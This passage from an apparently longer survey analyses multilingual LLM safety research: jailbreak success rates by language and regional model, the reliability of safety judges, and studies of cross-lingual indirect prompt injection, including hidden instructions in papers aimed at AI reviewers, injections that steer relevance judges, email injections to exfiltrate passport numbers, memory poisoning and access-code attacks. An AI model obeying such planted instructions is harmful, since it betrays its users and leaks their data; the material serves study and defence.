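The two patterns are clearest in Swahili. It was among the least effective attack languages against the five vulnerable models, with success rates of 3% to 13%, and the most effective against the three safer ones, at 18% to 41%. This is probably because the vulnerable models write Swahili too poorly to give a useful answer, while the safer ones write it well enough to answer but have not learned to refuse in it. Without Swahili, Sabiá-3's average in other languages would be 5.9%, about the same as its rate in Portuguese, and ANITA's would be 7.7%, slightly below its rate in Italian.

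Silva and Westphall advise caution about their Swahili results because machine translation was less reliable in that language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the higher rate of unsafe answers in Swahili is real, at least for models based on Llama 3. It tested Llama 3 8B on MultiJail prompts, which native speakers had translated into Swahili. GPT-4o judged 129 of 311 Swahili answers unsafe (41%), compared with 9 of 314 English answers (3%). Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers and counted 133 and 8. The Llama 3.1 reference model in the Brazilian study had almost the same rates, 39% in Swahili and 3% in English.

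AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 shares that ancestry but had an attack success rate of only 9% in Swahili. Continued training on Nordic text may have weakened its Swahili, so the low rate could reflect poor language ability rather than safety. The refusal rates do not show whether this is so, because the rubric counts irrelevant answers as refusals. In the twelve other languages, GPT-SW3 has a refusal rate of 75.1% and an attack success rate of 24.0%, which leaves less than 1% for all other outcomes. The refusals therefore probably include many nonsensical answers.

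### What a score above zero means

Silva and Westphall count an attack as a success if its StrongREJECT score is above zero. The lowest such score is 0.125, which an answer gets when the judge rates it one step above the minimum on one scale and at the minimum on the other. Nguyen and colleagues require a score above 0.5.

The average scores show roughly how much this matters. Dividing the average score by the success rate gives the average score of a successful answer, which was 0.52 for LLaMAntino-2 and about 0.70 for BgGPT-7B. Many of the answers counted as successes were therefore fairly useful to an attacker. Given LLaMAntino-2's average, at most 39% of its answers can have scored above 0.5, compared with a reported success rate of 49.6%. The averages for BgGPT-7B set no such limit. A stricter threshold would lower the rates but could not close the gap between Sagui, with an average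 score of 0.377, and Sabiá-3, with 0.049. It could matter more in Swahili, where the safer models may comply but write answers with little substance.

### Arabic models and their judges

Published attack success rates for Arabic range from below 1% to around half of all prompts, sometimes across versions of the same model. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but speak and often type in regional dialects, so researchers have to choose which to test or cover both.

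Abdelnasser and colleagues collected prompts from existing safety datasets, added 100 about defamation, and had people confirm that each was harmful. This left 8,270 prompts in standard Arabic, which Gemini 3.5 Flash translated into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. A native speaker checked 120 of the Egyptian translations and found them good, but the translations into the other four dialects have not been checked this way.

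Three safety classifiers judged all 49,620 answers from each of the models tested, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. Two experts also labelled a sample of 1,440 answers, and a third settled disagreements. The second column shows how many of the answers the experts labelled unsafe were caught by each classifier, and the rest show attack success rates.

| Judge | Unsafe answers caught | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
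|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (counting "controversial" answers) | 89.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority of the three | 28.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

Karnak is by far the least safe of the three models in every row except PolyGuard's, where it is the safest. PolyGuard missed more than nine in ten unsafe answers, so its ranking deserves little weight. A majority vote did not help, because the two weak judges usually outvoted the good one.

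Even Qwen3Guard's rates may be too low. In the labelled sample, people judged 67 of the 744 answers it had passed (9%) to be unsafe. The share in the full test should be smaller, because the sample deliberately included many doubtful answers. But Qwen3Guard passed more than 95% of ALLaM's answers, so if even 5% of those were unsafe, the true rate would be about twice the reported 4.4%.

Attack success rates depended less on dialect than on the choice of model. Abdelnasser and colleagues averaged the rates over eleven types of harm, weighted equally. Karnak's rate rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 25.4% in the dialects, and Fanar's rose from 11.4% to 12.9%. ALLaM's fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, a change that chance could explain. People identified more than 98% of the labelled answers as standard Arabic, so the models usually understood dialect but did not reply in it.

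Requests that infringe copyright or other intellectual property revealed one large weakness that is not visible in the averages. They succeeded against Karnak about 60% of the time in every variety of Arabic, and against ALLaM 22.9% of the time in standard Arabic and 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic.

#### Prompts that people wrote to succeed

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Experts wrote 801 prompts in standard Arabic, using tactics such as role play, stories and gradual escalation, and people rated the answers on a four-point scale from safe to extremely unsafe. Most of the seven models failed on about half the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 68% of the prompts safely, ALLaM 7B 58% and GPT-4o 54%.

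These prompts are harder by design because, for each scenario, the experts tried to get the most unsafe answer they could and recorded the prompt that worked best. Undisguised requests were among the most effective, with success rates above 60%, as expected if the experts had kept mainly requests that worked. The result shows that skilled attackers can often succeed in Arabic, but it does not estimate how often ordinary harmful requests do.

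ALLaM's lead over GPT-4o also calls for caution. A quarter of the prompts concern Islamic and Arab culture, including religious accuracy and local customs, where a Saudi model has an obvious advantage. M Saiful Bari, who co-wrote the study, was also the first author of the paper that introduced ALLaM. ALLaM still gave unsafe answers to 70% of the prompts that used storytelling or role play.

Abed and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were safe. It flagged about 22% of the unsafe answers and classified about 50% of all answers correctly. Because roughly half the answers were unsafe, it must also have flagged about 22% of the safe ones, so it did no better than guessing.

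#### Ordinary questions in dialect

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates. Native speakers wrote natural-sounding questions in standard Arabic and five dialects, and the team tested seven models on 500 of them. The share of answers that GPT-5.2 judged unsafe ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini. The second version of Fanar, the only Arabic-specialised model, gave five unsafe answers (1.0%), fewer than Llama 3.1 8B (2.0%).

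A human annotator relabelled 242 of the answers and agreed with the judge on 77.7% of them, a kappa of 0.44. Most of the judge's errors were unsafe answers that it had marked as safe. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that the annotator called roughly a third of the sample unsafe. The sample must have contained many doubtful answers, because the judge flagged only 60 of all 3,500. Even so, the true rates are almost certainly higher than the reported ones, which Zaghouani and colleagues call conservative for this reason. The difference between five unsafe answers and ten is also too small to show that Fanar is safer than Llama.

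#### Why the three tests disagree

The choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap between ASAS and the other two. The ASAS experts searched for attacks that worked, whereas *ArabicDialectSafety* contains ordinary questions and *SalamahBench* mixes plain and adversarial prompts. ASAS also defines harm more broadly, since an answer with even a subtle bias is rated "slightly unsafe", which counts against the model.

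The choice of judge can explain much of the difference between *SalamahBench* and the results of Zaghouani and colleagues. In *SalamahBench*, Fanar 2 had a rate of 9.2% with Qwen3Guard as judge but 1.7% with PolyGuard, which is close to the 1.0% that Zaghouani and colleagues report. Studies also test different versions of a model, which makes their results harder to compare. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested a larger ALLaM through its public chat page and found that it consistently resisted jailbreaks and injections, but the test had only 23 prompts, too few to estimate a success rate.

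### Models from India and East Asia

The evidence for Indian models is better than for most other Asian models. *IndicSafeEval*, the test of persuasive prompts from the previous section, includes Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter Indian model. Averaging *IndicSafeEval*'s results over six strategies and four Indian languages gives a success rate of about 70% for Sarvam-M, 74% for Gemma 3 4B and 77% for Qwen3 8B. Sarvam-M was about as easy to persuade as these smaller general-purpose models. Nanda had a lower average, probably because it is weak in Bengali and Punjabi.

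*Inspect India Evals* (2026) also found Sarvam-M no worse than the other models it tested. Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B refused up to 80% of jailbreaks spread over several messages, compared with 60% for Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*AnswerCarefully* (2025) asked 12 models commonly used in Japan straightforward safety questions and had people rate the answers. Safety varied greatly, and few of the models were thought to have had safety training in Japanese. *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (2025) compared LLM-jp, a native Japanese model, with models trained mainly on English and Chinese. LLM-jp refused only 0.3% of the prompts, the lowest share of the three, and was more likely to give toxic answers. The refusal rate does not give an attack success rate, because stereotype-triggering prompts can have harmless answers.

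Chae and colleagues compared Korean models from LG and Naver as well as the Thai and Nordic models. Attack success rates for models from companies known mainly in their home countries ranged from 32.2% to 73.6%. They also count China's Qwen and France's Mistral as sovereign models, so any conclusion about "local" models depends heavily on which models are included.

### Are local models less safe?

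Many models built for one language or region comply with harmful requests more often than general-purpose models of similar size. In the Brazilian study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 10% of requests in Portuguese, 6% in Italian, 7% in Swedish and 20% in Bulgarian. Five of the eight specialised models, all similar in size to Llama, complied far more often in their own language. ANITA was about level with Llama, and Sabiá-3 and BgGPT-Gemma-2 complied less often. In Arabic, Abdelnasser and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.8, a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, the same number as Fanar 2. With Qwen3Guard as judge, Qwen 3.8's attack success rate was 1.4% in standard Arabic and 2.5% to 3.6% in the dialects, lower than the overall rate of any of the three Arabic models. Qwen3Guard could favour Qwen 3.8 because the same company makes both, but Qwen 3.8's rates were also low with Llama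 Guard 4 as judge, except in Moroccan Arabic.

There are too many exceptions to conclude that specialising makes a model less safe. SEA-LION improved on its base models, Sarvam-M roughly matched its general-purpose rivals, and the newer BgGPT had less than half of Llama's attack success rate in Bulgarian. These cases fit the explanation that a specialised model's safety depends largely on the safety training its developer adds or preserves from the base model. However, a low rate alone does not prove that a model has had such training, because attacks can also fail when a model gives irrelevant or incoherent answers, as some country-specific models did in XL-SafetyBench.

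A developer who tests a model only in the language it was built for can also miss its worst weakness. Sabiá-3's attack success rate was 5.4% in Portuguese but 36% in Swahili. Few of its intended users speak Swahili, but an attacker could still choose it.

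## Instructions hidden in text: does the language of the injection matter?

Translating a harmful request can help an attacker because models learn to refuse mostly in English. Translating an injection could instead weaken the attack, because the model has to understand the planted instruction to carry it out. But it could also strengthen the attack if the model has learned to resist planted instructions mainly in English.

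### Three languages in one test

In an indirect injection, the planted instruction, the text around it and the instruction the model should follow can each be in a different language. In the guesthouse example, the traveller writes in English, while the reviews and the owner's planted sentence are in Portuguese. If the assistant obeys the owner, the cause could be the language of the planted sentence, the language of the reviews or the contrast with the traveller's English. A tester has to change one language at a time to find out.

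Early research on machine translation shows how easily the effect of English can be confused with the effect of an injection being in the same language as the surrounding text. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, planted English instructions in text that models were supposed to translate. Larger models were sometimes easier to divert than smaller ones. According to *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), the attacks often got a model to answer a question instead of translating it, especially when the source text was in English. But an English source text also matched the language of the planted instruction, so either English itself or the match may explain the result.

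Other tests change the language of the whole scenario. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, Madhusudhanan (2026) tested the Indian model Sarvam-105B on eight scenarios, each written in English, Tamil and Tanglish, an informal mix of Tamil and English. Injections succeeded in 5 of 16 trials in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan warns against ranking the languages on such small counts. Each scenario ran twice, so the trials were not independent, but even if they had been, chance would have produced a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil about 17% of the time.

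The study shows that a model can detect an injection and still follow it. Sarvam's reasoning was visible in 20 trials, at least five of them in Tamil, and it identified the planted instruction in all 20. Three of these attacks succeeded, and in two of the three the reasoning also identified the text as untrusted.

### Hidden instructions in 484 papers

Researchers have tested injections in academic papers because some authors already use them. In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions in papers on the preprint site arXiv, aimed at any language model that a reviewer might use. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o reviewed two papers five times each with such an instruction added. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8, but GPT-4o rated the papers very highly even without the instruction, which left little room for the instruction to raise the ratings.

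Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, avoided that problem by testing an instruction to reject the paper and give it a low score. They took 484 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference and hid the instruction in white text at the bottom of the first page. They tested five versions of each paper, one without the instruction and one each with it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic, using machine translation for the last three. The papers and the reviewing instructions stayed in English, so only the language of the injection changed.

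Meta's Llama 3, running on a laptop, reviewed the papers. It gave each version a score out of ten and one of six decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The table compares these with the score and decision it gave the same paper without an injection.

| Language of injection | Average change in score | Decision changed | Decision harsher | Accept to borderline or worse | Accept to strong reject |
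|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

Under the study's formulas, the last two columns are shares of all 484 papers, not just those Llama 3 had accepted before the injection. The figures near 52% for three languages suggest that it had accepted only slightly more than half of the papers and that the injection reversed nearly all of those acceptances.

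The English and Japanese injections led to harsher decisions about equally often, but the English one lowered them further. Every accepted paper that the English injection downgraded went straight to "strong reject", compared with about four in five for Japanese and two in five for Chinese. The effect weakened from English to Japanese to Chinese, and the Arabic injection had no effect.

The hidden instruction demands rejection, which is odd because the imagined attacker is the paper's author, who would want praise. The effect of demanding rejection is easier to measure on good papers, because their scores can drop further, but a demand for praise might succeed at a different rate.

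### Why the Arabic injection failed

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 may follow instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers concentrate their training on English. This is plausible, but the experiment leaves several other explanations open.

The Arabic injection may have had no effect, so even 19.8% is probably not a meaningful success rate. With the injection, 19.8% of decisions (about 96 papers) became harsher, and 17.2% (about 83) changed in some other way, mostly by becoming more lenient. Chance could easily produce this difference. Adding any text to a paper can change a close decision, even when the model's answers contain no randomness. The study had no control version with a harmless hidden Arabic sentence, which would have shown how often this happens.

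The choice of model matters too. According to *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Meta's documentation for the Llama 3 family lists eight supported languages, none of them Japanese, Chinese or Arabic, so a lack of official support can't explain why Arabic injections failed while Japanese and Chinese ones worked. Llama 3 may have been trained on much less Arabic than Chinese, but results from one model can't show whether Arabic injections are weaker in general. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 13 models as reviewers and found that vulnerability varied widely, with GPT-5 nearly unaffected.

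Machine translation is a bigger concern here than in tests with hundreds of prompts, because the study used the same Arabic sentence in all 484 papers. If the software translated that sentence badly, every paper contained the same error, and adding more papers would not average it out.

The Arabic text may also have been damaged before it reached Llama 3. The test software extracted the text of each paper from a PDF file. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape when they join, so extraction programs sometimes reverse the text or break words apart. The paper does not report checking the extracted text. Printing a few of the Arabic versions would have shown whether this had happened.

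Truncation is a less likely explanation. Llama 3 received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, which could have cut off some injections. But the English injection was in the same place on the page and changed 99.6% of decisions. Truncation could explain the Arabic result only if the extraction software had moved the Arabic text further down.

### One instruction, eight languages

A later experiment found that Arabic injections can work well. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Search companies and researchers use such judgments to evaluate search engines, so people who publish web pages have a reason to manipulate the judgments.

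They added two kinds of text to passages from a standard collection: an instruction aimed at the model acting as judge, and the search query itself, which makes a passage look relevant without telling the model to do anything. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is how often the model rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

| Language of added text | GPT-OSS-20B: instruction | GPT-OSS-20B: query | Qwen3-32B: instruction | Qwen3-32B: query |
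|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 27% | 54% | 38% |
| Russian | 38% | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 31% | 54% | 36% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| Arabic | 25% | 28% | 50% | 35% |
| Thai | 22% | 30% | 43% | 35% |
| Swahili | 18% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Irish | 21% | 25% | 31% | 31% |

The models made many such errors without any injection, so these figures are not attack success rates. The rise above the first row is the better measure. The English instruction raised GPT-OSS's rate by 47 percentage points, and the Russian one raised it by 16. No other translation raised it by more than 6, and the Thai, Swahili and Irish ones did not raise it. The paper nevertheless concludes that injections consistently raised false positives in every language and model.

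By contrast, every translated instruction raised Qwen3's rate, and the Russian one raised it more than the English one. The Arabic instruction, which barely affected GPT-OSS, nearly doubled Qwen3's false positives. So Arabic probably failed against Llama 3 because of something about that model or that test.

Small differences in the table mean little. The rates without an injection are 22% and 26% in the table but 19% and 23% elsewhere in the paper, and this discrepancy is as large as some of the apparent effects.

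Language mattered much less when the added text was the search query. The rates ranged from 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and from 30% to 38% for Qwen3. The model only has to recognise that the passage concerns the same subject as the query, and translation seems to interfere less with this than with obeying an instruction. For GPT-OSS, the query worked slightly better in Vietnamese, Russian and Thai than in English, so a page's author would gain more from an English instruction but would lose nothing by translating an added query.

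Vo and colleagues also tested whether the effect of language on these query injections depended on the model, and found that it did (*p* < 0.001). But with about 175,000 judgments, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, and the combination of model and language accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their measure of error. The contrast between the two models in the instruction columns is stronger evidence that the effect of language depends on the model.

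### Translating attacks on Gemini

Both previous tests used a fixed instruction that was not adapted to the model. A determined attacker would try many wordings and keep the best. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) automated that search for Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In their tests, Gemini handles a user's e-mail, and the conversation already contains private information, such as a passport number. An e-mail from the attacker contains an instruction to send the number to an outside address. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes the right tool call with the right number.

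One study took English injections that a search had found against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the injections, especially those that had worked well in English. Some that had worked poorly in English did better in translation, with the largest gains in Chinese.

These results do not establish that Gemini 2.0 resists injections better in other languages, because the search for successful injections was run in English. Suppose the search tries 1,000 English wordings and keeps the 50 most successful. Their success depends partly on their exact wording, which translation does not preserve. Paraphrasing them in English would probably have lowered their success too. Injections that had nearly always failed, by contrast, could hardly do worse in any language. A fair test would compare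 each translation with an English paraphrase, or repeat the search in German.

Shi and colleagues at Google present this as a baseline result, not a systematic study. It still means that attackers have little reason to translate an English injection that works, though translation gives them a few easy extra attempts when an injection keeps failing.

The report also warns against mistaking incompetence for security. Models that followed instructions better were in some cases easier to attack, and a model that fails to follow an injection may also fail to follow its user's instructions. Similarly, GPT-OSS may have ignored the Swahili instruction because it treated it as untrusted or because it didn't understand it. If it didn't understand it, a successor more fluent in Swahili could be more vulnerable.

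### English instructions in documents in other languages

An attacker can plant an injection written in English in a Burmese news article. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping the injection in English and changing only the language of the surrounding document.

The injections target the memory feature of chat assistants, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. They try to make the assistant save a false fact. For example, a marketing page might lead it to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which would bias its shopping advice for weeks. An attack counts as successful if the assistant saves a memory with the intended meaning.

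The multilingual test used 200 documents, mostly BBC news articles, with ten in each of 20 languages ranging from French and Japanese to Igbo, Kirundi and Burmese. The table compares these results with those for 500 English documents, where the false memories were about things such as the user's preferences and beliefs. The stronger attack came from an automated search, and the weaker one from earlier research.

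| Model | Stronger attack: English documents | Stronger attack: other languages | Weaker attack: English documents | Weaker attack: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 62.8% | 73.5% |
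| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95.5% | 79.0% | 77.0% |

The language of the document made almost no difference to how often the attacks succeeded, even though an English instruction might stand out more in foreign text. Only Kimi's rates changed by more than four percentage points, rising for one attack and falling for the other.

The comparison has three limitations. The English set draws on 15 kinds of source, including legal filings and code, so the two sets differ in more than language. Pulipaka and colleagues also report only an average over the 20 languages, which could hide a large effect in one of them. Finally, only the documents changed language, so the results show that someone who works in English is at risk from foreign-language documents, but not what happens when the user writes in Burmese too.

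### Setting the two instructions against each other

In July 2026, *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* introduced XIH-Bench, a test set that pairs two conflicting instructions and sets the language of each separately. This makes it possible to change only the language of the instruction the model should follow, which none of the earlier studies did. Each instruction can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which gives 36 combinations.

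The benchmark covers three kinds of conflict, with the higher-ranked source named first: system against user, system against tool output, and user against tool output. The last is closest to the guesthouse review. The tasks are also of four kinds:

- In rule-following tasks, the two instructions demand incompatible formats, such as bullet points and plain text.
- In translation tasks, the higher instruction asks for a passage in Korean, and the lower one asks a question about the passage.
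- In persona tasks, the instructions give the model two different identities.
- In access-code tasks, the lower instruction tries to get past a password check.

The main measure is the Hierarchy Compliance Rate (HCR), which compares the model's score when the lower instruction is present with its score when it is absent:

HCR = score with the conflict / score without the conflict

When GPT-5 mini received a system instruction in English and a conflicting user instruction in Hindi, it scored 80.9, compared with 97.0 without the conflict. Its HCR was therefore 80.9 / 97.0, or 83.4%. With the languages swapped, it scored 68.6 with the conflict and 98.4 without it, for an HCR of 69.7%.

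The HCR divides the score under conflict by the score without a conflict, so that ordinary incompetence isn't mistaken for disobedience. With the system instruction in English, the smaller GPT-5 nano had an HCR of about 88% whether the tool output was in Hindi or English. Its score under conflict was much lower with Hindi tool output (64.4, against 84.4 with English), but so was its score without a conflict (73.1 against 95.5), presumably because it handled the Hindi material worse.

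The HCR is better read as a measure of how much a lower-ranked instruction disturbs the model than as a measure of attack success. A low HCR does not necessarily mean a high attack success rate, because a model given conflicting instructions may follow neither, and most of the conflicts concern harmless matters such as formatting.

In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, which reports results for 13 models, HCR varied far more between models than between languages. GPT-5's average HCR was above 95% in every language, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 61% and Qwen3-30B about 21%. The gap between a model's best and worst languages was at most 17.5 percentage points. Larger models did not always do better. The three Llama models had similar HCRs despite ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B had a lower HCR than Qwen3-4B.

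### Why English instructions are hard to override

The table shows the HCR for each language in each position, averaged over all 13 models and the three kinds of conflict. A high figure in the first column means that models usually follow a higher-ranked instruction in that language. A low figure in the second column means that they often follow a lower-ranked instruction in that language over the higher-ranked one.

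| Language | As the higher-ranked instruction | As the lower-ranked instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| German | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| Chinese | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| French | 52.9% | 54.8% |
| Hindi | 52.1% | 56.0% |

English is the strongest language in both the higher-ranked and lower-ranked positions, and Hindi is the weakest. The average HCR was 60.9% when an English instruction outranked a Hindi one, and 50.6% when the Hindi instruction outranked the English one. The ranking of the two sources was equally clear in both cases, so the 10.3-point difference came from language alone.

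The benchmark's creators attribute this to differences in how well models follow instructions in each language. A model that follows instructions most reliably in English is also more likely to obey injected instructions in English. The creators suggest that models follow English instructions best because English dominates their pre-training data. This explanation is consistent with Google's warning that better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages.

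Lower-ranked instructions were hardest to override in English for eight of the 13 models, in Chinese for three and in Hindi for two. The clearest exception to the English majority was GPT-5 nano, which had an HCR of 71% when the lower-ranked instruction was in Hindi and 84% when it was in English.

#### Do models favour their home language?

If models favour English because they are familiar with it, models that specialise in other languages should favour those instead. The paper reports that Qwen3-30B, from China, favours Chinese, and that Mistral-Small, from France, favours German, Spanish and French. It warns that instructions in a favoured language could have undue influence even when they come from an untrusted source.

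The figures support half of this claim. Qwen3-30B had an HCR of 25.2% when the higher-ranked instruction was in Chinese, and about 20% when it was in any of the other languages. On average, Mistral-Small also followed the higher-ranked instruction better when it was in one of the three European languages than when it was in English, Hindi or Chinese.

The half that matters for injections has much weaker support. In Qwen3-30B, Chinese was no harder to override than the other languages were on average, once Hindi is left out. Lower-ranked Chinese instructions had an HCR of 19.9%, compared with an average of 21.2% for the other five languages, but that average falls to 19.6% without Hindi (27.5%). In Mistral-Small, the European languages' apparent advantage also disappears without Hindi. English was the hardest language to override in both models, so an attacker would have no clear reason to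 prefer Chinese over English against Qwen3-30B.

### Conflicts between languages and within one

Models resolved conflicts better when the two instructions were in different languages. The average HCR was 3.0 percentage points higher than when both were in the same language. It was higher for 12 of the 13 models and for all 15 language pairs, by 2.2 to 4.0 points depending on the pair.

The advantage varied with the kind of conflict. Calculated from the paper's results, it was 1.3 points for system against tool output, 1.6 for system against user, and 6.2 for user against tool output, which is the conflict most like an ordinary indirect injection. The next table gives the HCR for user against tool output, averaged over the 13 models. Lower figures are better for the attacker.

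| Injection in tool output | English user | German user | Hindi user | Chinese user | Spanish user | French user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| German | 62.3 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 68.8 | 63.6 |
| Hindi | 64.8 | 66.0 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| Chinese | 58.3 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Spanish | 60.7 | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
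| French | 61.4 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 64.0 | 57.4 |

For every user language, injections were most disruptive when written in that same language. English injections were the second most disruptive for four of the five other user languages, and close to second for the fifth.

When a system instruction conflicted with tool output, however, an English injection was the most disruptive, or within half a point of the most disruptive, whatever the language of the system instruction. English would therefore be a good choice for an attacker who knows neither the user nor the application.

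The benchmark paper suggests that a change of language helps a model keep the two sources apart. An instruction in the user's own language looks like something the user might have written, while one in another language is easier to recognise as coming from another source. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because it did not examine the models' internal workings. The hypothesis fits the finding that the effect almost disappears in the GPT models, which separate the sources well anyway, and is greatest in the Mistral models, which separate them poorly. The effect also holds for format rules and translation tasks but not for personas, an exception the paper does not explain.

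In the memory study, it made no difference whether the injection and the document were in the same language. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding above, because the user's request in that study was in English, like the injection. The effect may depend on whether the injection's language differs from that of the user's request, rather than from that of the surrounding text.

### The access-code test

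Most of the conflicts in XIH-Bench aren't attacks, but the access-code tasks are closer to real attacks. In these tasks, the higher-ranked instruction contains a secret code and tells the model to reply "Access Granted" only to someone who gives the code. The lower-ranked text tries to get the same reply without it. The model passes if it doesn't grant access, reveal the code or repeat much of the protected instruction. The score without a conflict comes from ordinary login attempts with a right or wrong code.

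The paper gives averages for these tasks over six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Language | HCR with the access rule in this language | HCR with the attack in this language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| German | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Hindi | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Chinese | 46.1% | 45.2% |
| Spanish | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| French | 45.5% | 49.1% |

On average, attacks in every language cut the models' scores roughly in half. Attacks in Chinese did the most damage, and the other five languages, including English, were within two points of each other. The language of the access rule mattered somewhat more than the language of the attack. Models defended rules in Hindi best, although they scored lowest in Hindi on the benchmark as a whole. Having the rule and the attack in different languages helped the defence by only about 1.3 points.

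Two features of the test may have hidden larger differences between languages. The reply "Access Granted" stayed in English in every version, so even the Chinese attacks contained the key English words. Some attacks also included long strings of meaningless symbols, which were left unchanged because translating them would have been pointless. These attacks depend less on language than a plainly worded instruction does.

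### Whether translation helps the attacker

In most of these tests, translating an English injection weakened it or made little difference. Translation weakened injections most against GPT-OSS-20B, where instructions in seven other languages had little or none of the English one's effect, except in Russian, where the effect was moderate. The English instruction also affected Llama 3 more strongly than the Japanese and Chinese ones. GPT-5 resisted the conflicts in XIH-Bench almost equally well in all six languages, so translation would help an attacker little there. Translation usually made Gemini 2.0 harder to attack, though the injections had been optimised in English.

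Some models are exceptions. Qwen3-32B responded more strongly to a Russian instruction than to an English one, and GPT-5 nano was easier to disrupt in Hindi. Translating an injection into the user's own language also helps the attacker. If the victims work in Spanish, an injection is probably more effective in Spanish, at least when it competes with the user's instruction rather than the system's. The guesthouse owner's foreign guests mostly ask their questions in English, so his sentence would work better in English than in Portuguese.

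This differs from the early results on harmful requests, where translation into Zulu raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 1% to 53%. Translation helped there because the model had learned to refuse the requests in English. Models do not refuse requests to praise a breakfast or reject a paper, whatever the language, so translating these injections mostly makes them harder for the model to understand. Translation might help an injection that asks for something openly harmful, but these studies did not test one across languages.

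There is the least evidence for languages with little data. XIH-Bench includes none of them, and the relevance study includes only Swahili and Irish, in which injected instructions had no effect on GPT-OSS and a small effect on Qwen3. As with harmful requests, these injections could become more effective as models understand the languages better, unless developers also teach models to disregard them.

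All these tests also leave out two advantages that translation might give an attacker. A detector built for English may miss a translated injection, even if the model behind it is less likely to follow the injection in translation than in English. An attacker can also plant the same instruction in several languages at once. None of the studies measured an any-language rate for injections, so it is unknown whether a model that resists an instruction in English, Russian and Chinese separately would also resist all three on the same page.

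## Agents working in languages other than English

Suppose a man asks an agent, in Swahili, to forge a doctor's note and e-mail it to his employer. The attack succeeds only if the agent sends the e-mail, which a tester can check in the mailbox without judging how convincing the Swahili sounds. But the attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent being unable to find the employer's address.

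### Checking actions instead of text

Most tests of agents use imitation tools in a simulated environment. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and determined success from the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls. This kind of check can work the same way in every language, so it avoids many of the errors made in judging written answers in languages such as Igbo.

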